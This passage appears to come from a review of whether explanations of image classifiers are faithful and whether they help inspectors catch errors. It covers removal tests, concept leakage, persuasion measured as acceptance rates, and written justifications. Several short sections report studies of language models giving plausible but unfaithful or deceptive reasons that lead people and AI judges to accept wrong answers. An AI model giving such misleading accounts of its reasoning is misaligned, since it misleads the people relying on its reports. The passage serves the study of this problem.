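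The experiments compared here also differed in their participants, questions and concept quality. A direct test would use one classifier that wrongly relies on the background. One group of people would see crops of the background, another would see whole scenes in which it recurs, and a third would see the same scenes beside examples from the other class. For the casting classifier, these displays would be patches of blue conveyor, complete photographs of cracked castings on blue conveyors, and those photographs next to photographs of sound castings on grey conveyors.

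## How can a faithful explanation be told from a merely persuasive one?

An inspector can notice that the casting classifier relies on the blue conveyor only if the explanation shows the conveyor. If the explanation lists "dark line" and "jagged edge" instead, the inspector would probably find it convincing, because those are good reasons to call something a crack. The inspector would then probably miss that the classifier still relies mainly on the conveyor.

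Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. For instance, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce the kind of reasons people give, but the classifier may not have used those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

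### Why approval is not evidence

People who could tell whether an explanation matched the classifier's reasoning would already understand the classifier, and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's approval of an explanation measures its plausibility. Scoring explanations against an answer key made by people also measures plausibility. For example, if inspectors outline the crack in each photograph and an engineer checks whether the heatmap falls inside the outline, a heatmap that correctly shows the classifier relying on the conveyor gets a low score.

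Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that labels texts and highlights random meaningful words when the label is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the label less when they saw highlighted commas and would therefore make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program chose its labels.

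A real system is unlikely to be so extreme, but any tendency for explanations to look worse when the classifier is wrong will help users in the same way. An inspector might be happy with that, but an engineer who used those explanations to repair the classifier would change the wrong thing.

Researchers can avoid the problem by introducing the flaw themselves, as in the black border experiments, because they then know what the explanation should show. Engineers at a plant don't know their classifier's flaws in advance, so they have to compare the explanation with the classifier's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests for models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, which would include the Airbus classifier.

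### Removing what the explanation cites

If an explanation cites the dark line, an engineer can retouch the line out of the photograph and see whether the score for "crack" falls. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two common measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the experimenter removes the cited features. Sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when the experimenter keeps only those features. If the score is 0.92 for the whole photograph, 0.30 without the line and 0.85 with everything except the line blanked out, the explanation does well on both measures.

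When the concepts are part of the classifier, experimenters can delete them directly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, because a better ranking makes the class score fall faster. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by the contributions their classifier computes than when they used other estimates of importance. In one layer, though, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions, because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. An explanation that cites these concepts is faithful, but it doesn't show why the classifier labeled a tool a drill rather than a riveter.

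In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a bird classifier kept its full accuracy of 76.46% when it used only the five most important concepts for each image. This is a fairly mild test, because each prediction typically depended on only about ten concepts without this limit.

Removal tests rely on the assumption that features contribute independently. If either the dark line or the jagged edge is enough for the classifier, removing the line alone changes nothing, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. The engineer may also make the opposite mistake, because retouching can leave a smudge unlike anything in the training photographs, which may itself lower the score. Retouching an area of the same size that the explanation doesn't cite gives a useful comparison.

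Engineers also need to repeat the test for each concept. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes an audit of two methods for detecting concepts in images. Faithfulness differed between the methods and from concept to concept.

Written justifications need a different version of the test, because a sentence doesn't mark any part of the input to remove. Sun describes a test in which the experimenter inserts a word into the input text. If the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. For castings, an engineer could photograph the same part on another conveyor and, if the label changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the conveyor. Sun cites critics who object that this only shows whether the label and the explanation are consistent, not whether the same computation produced both.

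Removal tests are especially hard to apply to language models that explain their own answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same input can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma can change the answer, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the feature being tested. A model may also keep its answer after the evidence is removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. They consider removal tests unsuitable for these models, but accept that an answer that stays the same when its stated reason is removed can be a sign of an unfaithful explanation.

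### Changing a concept inside the classifier

A concept bottleneck model computes the class from its concept values, so an engineer can change a value without changing the photograph. Lowering "pistol grip" from 0.8 to 0 should make "drill" less likely. *Why Fake?* (2026) applies a broader version of this test to programs that detect faked images. The experimenters copy the concept values of one image into the classifier's representation of another and check whether the prediction follows the copied values.

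If the prediction changes with the values, the classifier uses them. But the values may not mean what their names suggest, because of the information leakage described earlier. If the value for "pistol grip" also contains some information about the orange casing, copying the value transfers that information too, and the classifier passes the test even if its prediction depends on the casing.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a way to detect leakage when the true concepts are known. It compares the classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. If that best accuracy is 85% and the classifier reaches 92%, the other seven points must come from something else. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows an example of leakage in a single concept. Early in training, the values for "athletic performance" clearly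 separated three classes. After training with a penalty on leakage, the values for the three classes nearly coincided, as they should have.

People would expect that correcting a wrong concept value improves the prediction, and that a correction which makes it worse exposes an unfaithful explanation. Neither is always true. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "crack" as

2 × dark line + 2 × jagged edge − 1.5

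and labels the part cracked if the score is above 0. A hairline crack has a dark line (1) but no jagged edge (0). The classifier estimates these values as 0.2 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.7 and the right label, because the two errors cancel out. An inspector who corrects only the jagged edge lowers the score to −1.1 and makes the label wrong. Correcting both values gives 0.5 and the right label again. The explanation is faithful throughout, since the score comes from these two values and nothing else.

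In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) expect partial corrections of this kind in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all. They define harm as the increase in average error after a correction. In their experiments, harm was associated with incomplete sets of concepts, which leave out something that matters for the decision. Training the model to do well once every concept is correct did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that increased the error reduced the harm substantially.

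Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that it can be harmless if changing a concept leaves the leaked information intact and the information about each concept stays in its own part of the model. Verghese and colleagues proved that such conditions aren't enough by constructing cases that come arbitrarily close to satisfying them, yet in which corrections do arbitrarily large harm. Their proof doesn't show that such harm is common.

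### Predicting the output on changed inputs

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the classifier will do with other inputs. If the explanation is a small program, such as a decision tree, experimenters can count how often its output matches the classifier's. Otherwise, people have to use the explanation to predict the classifier's output, as they do in forward simulation tests.

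According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this kind of test depends on the assumption that two models which make the same predictions use the same reasoning. That assumption can fail for the orange drills, because "it goes by shape" and "it goes by colour" predict the same label for every one of them. The test therefore needs inputs for which rival explanations predict different labels.

If the list with "dark line" and "jagged edge" is a faithful explanation for the castings, lightening the line should lower the score for "crack", and moving the part to a grey conveyor should not. Testing the second prediction would show that the list omits the conveyor, but an engineer who changes only the features in the explanation will never test it.

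When people make the predictions, the result also depends on them. They may fail because they overlook a concept in the photograph, or succeed because the display almost reveals the answer, as in the experiment with beer reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, because they don't expect any explanation to pass every test. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be inputs where the two differ. For example, an explanation of the casting classifier might be accurate for ordinary cracks but poor for a defect that turns up once a year.

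Different tests of faithfulness may also give different results. Sun trained language models to score better on one measure of the faithfulness of their step-by-step reasoning, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. If a supplier reports a single faithfulness score, its explanations may therefore still do poorly on other measures.

### Why concept explanations can be unfaithful

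Concept explanations have two weaknesses of their own, and Ramaswamy and colleagues measured both. One is that the explanation depends on the labelled images that supply the concepts, as in the hockey arena comparison, which used the ADE20k and Pascal image collections. For a corn field, the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, so the dog concept may reflect the collection more than the classifier.

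The two collections also gave different results inside the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each collection to label 123 of the network's units, and 60 units received very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also compared the directions that TCAV found for 32 concepts with each collection. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost unrelated, yet both sets of directions detected their concepts fairly well. An engineer who takes a step in the "rock" direction could therefore get a different result depending on which collection was used to find that direction.

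The other weakness is that concepts can be harder to learn than the class they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored how well a simple model could recognise each concept from a network's activations, on a scale where 100% is perfect. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as markings and 65.9% for species. The explanation for "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, used these concepts:

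| Concept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

If a network recognises bathrooms better than it recognises any of these things, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom by finding a toilet and a shower. This isn't proof, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one, so the network could use a poorly detected shower along with many other clues. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

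*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows how completely a concept model can hide such faults. These models have a layer that converts an existing network's activations into concept values, and a final step trained to compute the class from those values. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with meaningless random combinations of activations. With enough of them, the model classified almost as well as the original network, and models with real concepts did only marginally better. The final step can recover the original activations from the random values, whatever those values are called.

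The researchers then used artificial images of single shapes, such as a red striped square, so they knew the true concepts. They compared the trained final step with the true rule for mapping the concepts to the 36 classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Class correct, trained final step | Class correct, true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
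| Very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of image, with 25% random errors in the labels | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Same kind of image, with labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

A person who reads the concepts at face value in effect applies the true rule. In the last row, that person would be right 4% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the classifier is always right. Random errors did little damage because they averaged out in training, but the object detector made consistent errors, and the concept layer learned them.

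Both papers recommend taking the concepts from images like those the classifier will see. Schmalwasser and colleagues also offer a check that needs no concept labels from the plant. An engineer trains a simple program to tell the labelled images from the plant's photographs and records its error rate ε. The value 2(1 − 2ε) is 0 if the program can only guess and 2 if it is always right. In their experiments, this value correlated above 0.9 with the concept layer's errors on the new images. Labelled images of household objects would probably give a high value when compared with photographs of castings.

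### The easiest list to read may be the least accurate

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) built *UFO*, a method that lets users choose how understandable and how faithful an explanation should be. Users can have a concept expressed as a yes or no, a probability, or any number, and the researchers consider yes or no the most understandable. Users can also have the explanation try to match the classifier's scores for every class or only its final choice, and the researchers consider matching all the scores more faithful.

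These are the top three concepts for "bedroom", always for the same classifier:

| Form of the concepts | Matching all class scores | Matching only the chosen class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| Probability | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
| Any number | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

Across the 20 scene types in this comparison, explanations in the form that produced "wardrobe, pitcher, flag" were closer to the classifier's scores than those in the form that produced "bed, building, pillow" (an average distance of 2.20 against 4.12). Yet most people would surely pick "bed, building, pillow", where building counts against a bedroom. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the top ten concepts from different settings, the median overlap was one or two concepts.

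The researchers conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful. Explanations that used yes-or-no concepts were less faithful than those that used unrestricted numbers in five of six comparisons. In the exception, the classifier only separated indoor from outdoor scenes, and the explanation had to match only its final choice.

Two choices by Ramaswamy and colleagues make the trade-off hard to interpret. They tested no users, so "understandable" describes the format of the explanation rather than anything people did with it. They also defined faithfulness as imitating the classifier's scores. As they acknowledge, an unrestricted number for "flag" can carry information about other things in the picture, which may partly explain why the explanation imitates the classifier so well. If so, "wardrobe, pitcher, flag" matches the classifier's output more closely but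 doesn't name what the classifier uses.

The lists disagree partly because the procedure gave each form of concept its own pool of candidates. Separate pools can't explain the difference within a row, such as bed and pillow versus cap and saucepan.

### Training an explanation to look right

A developer who sees a classifier's heatmap highlight the conveyor might train the classifier until the heatmap highlights the crack instead. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether such training changes what the classifier uses. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a background that correlated with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared training methods that use an outline of the clothing.

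Some of these methods penalised heatmaps that extended outside the outline or did not match it. They raised the share of the heatmap's weight on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the clothing, average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Another method trained the classifier on the clothing with everything else masked out. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heatmaps less. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, which a mask can remove, and less well for the tint.

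Dembinsky and colleagues also ran a removal test, which checks whether changing the highlighted regions affects the output. The results did not track accuracy or the appearance of the heatmaps. When the background matched the clothing 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made the classifier more robust and less reliant on the background, but the removal scores fell for all six explanation methods.

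In another case, a combination of the training methods made the classifier more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, and it improved the look of the heatmaps, but the removal scores fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps had shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier had. The untrained heatmaps could score very well because they pointed at the patch that the classifier was using. A high removal score can therefore come from an accurate explanation of a classifier that uses the wrong evidence. An engineer looking for faults needs that kind of explanation.

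These explanations were heatmaps, but the same risk applies to concept-based ones. A supplier could train a casting classifier until "dark line" comes first in every list of concepts, and the customer would need to move some parts to a grey conveyor to find out whether anything else about the classifier had changed.

### Measuring persuasion with two rates

None of these tests shows what an explanation does to the person reading it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, an effect that one of the studies calls "adversarial helpfulness". To measure persuasiveness, an experimenter needs two rates, each with and without the explanation:

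- the share of the classifier's right decisions that people accept
- the share of its wrong decisions that people accept

An explanation that helps people judge should lead them to accept more of the classifier's correct decisions, fewer of its wrong ones, or both. One that is merely persuasive leads them to accept more decisions of both kinds. The error rejection rate is the share of wrong decisions that people overrule, which is 100% minus the share they accept.

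Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right decisions from 90% to 96% and acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. There are two classes, "cracked" and "sound", so overruling a wrong label always gives the right one. This is what happens to 1,000 parts with a good classifier and with a poor one:

| | Classifier right 90% of the time: no explanation | With explanation | Classifier right 57% of the time: no explanation | With explanation |
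| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels that people overrule | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 258 of 430 | 172 of 430 |
| Right labels that people overrule | 90 of 900 | 36 of 900 | 57 of 570 | 23 of 570 |
| Human accuracy | 87.0% | 90.4% | 77.1% | 71.9% |

With both classifiers, the explanation makes people 6 points more accurate on right labels and 20 points less accurate on wrong ones, so they catch a third fewer errors. Their overall accuracy rises with one classifier and falls with the other, because the explanation raises it only when the classifier is right more than about 77% of the time. An experiment that uses a good classifier and reports only overall accuracy would therefore make this explanation look helpful. Even with the better classifier, people who accepted every label without looking would have scored 90.0%, almost the same as the 90.4% people reached with the explanation.

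The measure d′, from signal detection theory, reflects how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, whatever their general willingness to accept labels. It converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels to positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them. Here d′ is 1.53 without the explanation and 1.50 with it, so the explanation has made people readier to agree but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

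Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of error. With the better classifier, inspectors who see the explanation make 54 fewer needless overrulings per 1,000 parts but miss 20 more wrong labels. If a missed wrong label costs more than 2.7 times as much as a needless overruling, the plant is worse off with the explanation, even though its inspectors are right more often.

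## Do written justifications help people reject wrong classifications?

The experiments so far give little reason to expect that written justifications will help an inspector catch a classifier's errors. In most of them, written justifications made people more willing to accept the classifier's decisions, and people rejected about as many wrong ones as before, or fewer. A written justification takes a second or two to read, which would suit an inspector who has only a few seconds per part. But it should help only under certain conditions, which depend partly on how a program produces it.

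### Three ways to produce the sentence

A program can fill in a template from the classifier's own values, as in the Airbus sentence about the drill. Suppose a casting classifier adds up contributions from several concepts, and "dark line" and "jagged edge" contribute most to its score for "crack". The program then writes *This is a crack because it has a dark line and a jagged edge.* Unlike the other two methods, this guarantees that the sentence would be different if the classifier had relied on something else, because the same values determine both the label and the words.

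The second method uses another model to write a reason based on the photograph and the label. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) used such a model to justify bird classifications. A typical sentence mentioned "a yellow belly black stripes on its breast and a grey head". This kind of model produces what a person might write about that kind of bird. If its only inputs are the photograph and the label, it has no information about how the classifier arrived at the label.

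A second model can also reword an explanation that is already faithful, such as a list of concepts with their weights. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model may leave things out or invent causes. For example, if the blue conveyor had the most weight in the list, the model might omit it because it is an odd reason to call something a crack. They recommend restricting the prompt, requiring a set output format and adding a step that checks the text against the original explanation.

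In the third method, the model that classified the object also writes the reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, obtained both labels and reasons from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process behind its answer and writes the explanation in the same way as any other text. Asking for a reason can also change the answer. The written reason may still be faithful, but only the kinds of test described in the previous section could show that it is.

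### What a true sentence leaves out

Even the template can lead readers to conclusions that its sentences don't support. From the crack sentence, a reader might conclude that only the line and the edge counted, that the line counted more because it is mentioned first, or that a part without a jagged edge would pass.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves open. They showed 200 online participants four kinds of explanation: the structure of the model, a map of its decision regions, a counterfactual, and a ranking of features by importance. The models were simple enough for all the explanations to be faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it didn't. A counterfactual, for instance, gives the smallest change that would alter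 the outcome, but doesn't show how important the changed feature is.

Participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation conveyed than what it did not. They understood the feature rankings and the maps best, but also over-interpreted them most often. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

None of the four explanations was a sentence, so the result applies to written justifications only by inference. But a one-line reason is at least as easy to read as a feature ranking, and it leaves out more. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly. For the casting, that could mean adding "four other features also counted", which would take a little longer to read.

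### Decisions with and without written reasons

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed right advice from an AI and overrode wrong advice, with and without written explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice that people followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice that people overrode | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The first difference is statistically significant and the second is not. Judging from the published confidence interval, the true override rate with explanations could be from about 32% to 44%. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between the two. People may have become more likely to agree with advice in general.

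That could still be worthwhile. If the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 parts, the rates in the table would mean about 42 fewer needless overrulings and about 2 more missed errors. The plant would be better off unless a missed error cost more than 18 times as much as a needless overruling. If the true override rate were 32%, the threshold would drop to about 5 times, which a cracked part reaching a customer could easily exceed.

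In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested higher-quality reasons, written by people. Participants answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, each with four options. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, close to the 67% people scored alone in a pilot, so each had a chance to correct the other. The researchers shortened explanations from a preparation book to at most two sentences for the right answers, and wrote supporting arguments in the same tone for the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people who saw these arguments did worse than people who saw only its answer and its confidence.

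This was a hard test because someone had deliberately written a good argument for each wrong answer, but a language model that justifies whatever label it has given does much the same. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written reasons for calling news headlines true or false. Deceptive reasons strengthened people's belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did, and were more persuasive than honest reasons. Readers found logically invalid reasons less credible, so they detected some faults.

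*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes how a poor explanation of a wrong answer can alert people to the error, while a credible one can lead them to accept it. A developer who improves the written justifications without improving the classifier may therefore make errors harder to catch.

One experiment had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, designed to be plausible but not faithful. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, and a reason they disagree with may remind them of those opinions. An experienced inspector might react to a doubtful reason in the same way, but the result doesn't show that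 people rejected wrong answers in particular.

### Empty reasons and wrong ones

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an empty reason should affect them too. Researchers call empty explanations "placebic". For a casting, one might be *This is a crack because the analysis found the features of a crack.* *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments with placebic explanations. In one, people's trust in a program that recommended healthy choices changed by the same amount whether the explanation was real or empty. In another, people agreed with a classifier much more often when given empty explanations than when given none. However, two others found effects only when people believed that the explanation or decision came from a human.

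When a plant tests written justifications, it could therefore show a second group empty sentences instead. If both groups accept and reject the same decisions, the content of the justifications isn't helping.

Morrison and colleagues tested sentences that contained factual errors. They used a bird identification test to sort 136 people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Of the 136, 69 saw written reasons and the others saw the three training photographs most similar to the one being identified. Each person identified 12 birds alone and then again with the classifier's label and explanation. Half the labels were wrong. Half the explanations were also wrong, meaning they didn't fit the species named in the label. The researchers paired both right and wrong labels with both right and wrong explanations.

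With written reasons, accuracy rose from about 48% to 57% among experts and from about 6% to 46% among non-experts. Anyone who copied every label would have scored 50%, so the non-experts' improvement probably came almost entirely from copying. They scored 49% when the written reason was correct and 43% when it contained an error.

The closest measure to an error rejection rate was how often people who had first identified a bird correctly kept their answer when the label was wrong. Experts did this more often than non-experts. Whether the written justification was correct made no significant difference. Whether the photographs matched the label made a large difference. Experts kept their correct answer 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the wrong label, but only 29% of the time when all three did. Morrison and colleagues advise against comparing the two formats directly because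 they carry different information. Still, people can see at a glance that three photographs don't match a label, but to spot an error in a sentence they have to know, for example, that the species has no grey head.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "definitely" or "might be". This had no significant effect on how people used the advice. The tone did not depend on how certain the classifier was, and 31 participants commented that it should. The experiment had no group that saw labels without explanations, so it can't show whether written reasons were better than none.

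Spitzer and colleagues did include such a group. Their 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles, first alone, then with one of four kinds of support, and finally alone again. They also described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Support (40 people each) | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
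| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct reasons | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect reasons | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Every label was right, so for the three groups with labels, the first column shows only how often people accepted right decisions. The gap between correct and incorrect reasons was significant, but the experiment didn't measure how often people reject wrong labels. Persuasive reasons could produce the 92.5% without helping people judge the labels.

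In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, people who had seen incorrect reasons later did the task alone about as well as people who had seen only labels, and the gap between correct and incorrect reasons was not significant. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that incorrect reasons impair people's ability to do the task alone. There is somewhat better evidence that incorrect reasons confused people about the styles themselves, since their descriptions scored significantly lower than those of the label-only group. A trainee inspector who repeatedly reads wrong reasons for right labels might likewise learn the wrong signs of a crack.

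### Explaining unfamiliar concepts with analogies

A reader who doesn't know the terms in a justification can't check it. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem with analogies. A concept-based explanation of a prostate biopsy might cite "cribriform and fused glands", a term most people don't know. The analogy compares using this feature to recognising a unicorn by its horn. A hundred online workers wrote 600 such analogies.

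In the main experiment, 280 people without medical training judged cases of possible skin cancer with help from an imperfect AI, in five conditions with different explanations. The results confirmed that a lack of knowledge can stop people from understanding concepts. But the analogies did not improve people's understanding of the AI or help them decide when to follow it, and analogies that people could request sometimes made their decisions worse.

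The most effective version, which was also the plainest, left out the comparison and kept only the part about the disease. People who saw it rejected fewer of the AI's correct suggestions but also accepted more of its incorrect ones, so it made them more likely to agree with the AI.

Inspectors already know what a crack and a scratch are, so they need analogies less than these participants did. But if a classifier used concepts from image processing, such as "high local contrast", inspectors could find those unfamiliar too. Renaming the concept in the inspectors' own terms would probably help more than an analogy.

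### Asking one model to classify and explain

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can classify a part and justify the decision in one response. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for an explanation affects the label. They showed four models labelled photographs from two to four classes, with one or five photographs per class, and asked them to classify a new photograph. The classes came from collections of flowers, pets, everyday objects and textures. The models answered in five formats, and another AI model scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

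| Format | Average accuracy | Free of invented details | Cites features that separate the classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 93.8% | – | – |
| Sentence | 93.6% | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| List of features | 93.1% | 4.81 | 3.62 |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 4.77 | 3.91 |
| Formal logic | 90.1% | 4.40 | 3.10 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining makes classification harder, but the loss in accuracy was negligible when the explanations were ordinary sentences. Most of the loss with formal logic came from the smallest model, Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three models lost less than one percentage point on average.

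The quality of the explanations matters more for an inspector. Models sometimes gave the right label with a false reason, for example naming the correct flower but miscounting its petals. An inspector who checked that reason might overrule a correct decision. Explanations written as sentences also scored lower than lists of features on avoiding invented details, so an industrial plant using such a model might do better to ask for a short list.

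Explanations that cited features separating the chosen class from the others tended to accompany correct labels, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 in the first three explanation formats. The absence of such features may not be a useful warning sign for inspectors, though, because the scoring model also saw the photograph and the label. It may have given low scores because it recognised that the label was wrong. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of three researchers on a sample of the explanations, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plausible explanations generally make AI judges less likely to reject wrong answers.

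### Checking the sentence against the object

The best argument for written justifications is that they show the reader what to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite a similar finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues, that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's advice easier to verify. If a justification mentions an edge, for example, an inspector holding the part can check that edge quickly.

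Whether this works depends on what the sentence cites. Suppose the classifier has labelled a straight scratch as a crack:

| Reason given for "crack" | What the inspector finds | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has a jagged edge | The edge is straight | The inspector rejects the label |
| It has a dark line | True, but scratches have dark lines too | The wrong label looks well supported |
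| The metal has separated below the surface | Nothing visible either way | The inspector has to trust the classifier or order another test |
| It matches the pattern of a crack | Nothing to check | The inspector is no better informed |

Only the first reason exposes the error, because it is false, the inspector can see the feature it mentions, and that feature distinguishes cracks from scratches. A template will often produce such a reason, because if the classifier mistook a straight edge for a jagged one, the template will mention the jagged edge. A language model that processes the photograph again may mention the dark line instead, since that is true and also fits the label. A language model that makes fewer false statements will therefore expose wrong labels less often.

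The incorrect reasons in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues show the same difficulty. They referred to features that were visible in the building but belonged to a different style, so participants could not find the mistake from the photograph alone. They had to know the styles or click a button to read descriptions of them. Someone who already knew the styles might have caught the mistake at once, which is the main reason to hope that operators would do better than lay participants.

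A rough calculation with invented figures shows how often a written justification must expose an error to be worth showing. Suppose inspectors reject 40% of wrong labels when they see no justification. When they see one, they reject 90% if it contains a false statement they can check, but only 30% if it doesn't, because a plausible reason reassures them. Showing justifications then helps inspectors catch more errors if more than one in six wrong labels come with such a statement. If inspectors are in a hurry and reject only 60% even when the statement is false, the proportion must exceed one in three. A plant could estimate this proportion before involving any operators by collecting the classifier's known errors and counting how many of their justifications contain a false statement that inspectors could check.

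A written justification doesn't have to be faithful to help an inspector reject a wrong classification, because the inspector checks the part. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose treating language models' justifications as arguments for people to evaluate. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that concern applies more to an engineer repairing the classifier than to an inspector who has checked the part.

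The display could also give reasons for more than one class. For the scratch, it might read *Crack: dark line. Scratch: straight edge, even width.* This directs attention to the features that distinguish the two. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour showing evidence for and against each possible decision. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people are shown two explanations to encourage them to think more critically.

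Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this in a pilot with beer reviews, using highlighted words instead of sentences and 50 people per condition. When the classifier highlighted evidence only for its own answer, people relied on it more, even when it was wrong. Also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer reduced this effect, but people did slightly worse overall than with one-sided highlighting. The researchers therefore designed a display that shows evidence for the opposite answer only when the classifier's confidence is low. This display can't help when the classifier is confidently wrong, because the inspector then sees only the reasons for the wrong label.

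## Do explanations improve the decisions of factory inspectors?

Heatmaps can improve inspectors' decisions. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave factory workers heatmaps for a task much like their normal work, and the workers made far fewer mistakes. The evidence for concepts, typical examples and written justifications is much weaker, because most researchers who built these explanations for inspection tested the software rather than the inspectors' decisions.

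### The Siemens experiment

The experiment took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker looked at photographs of 200 printed circuit boards of four types and approved or rejected each board. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, for example because a component was missing or faulty. Workers had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board, and could compare each one with a photograph of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work.

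A classifier gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the classifier could make mistakes, but not how often it was right. They randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

All 56 available workers on one shift took part. Senoner and colleagues excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The other 48 averaged 13.8 years of work experience and made 9,600 judgements in total. Including the excluded workers did not change the conclusions.

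The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of faultless boards approved. It prevents the large number of faultless boards from dominating the result.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Classifier alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
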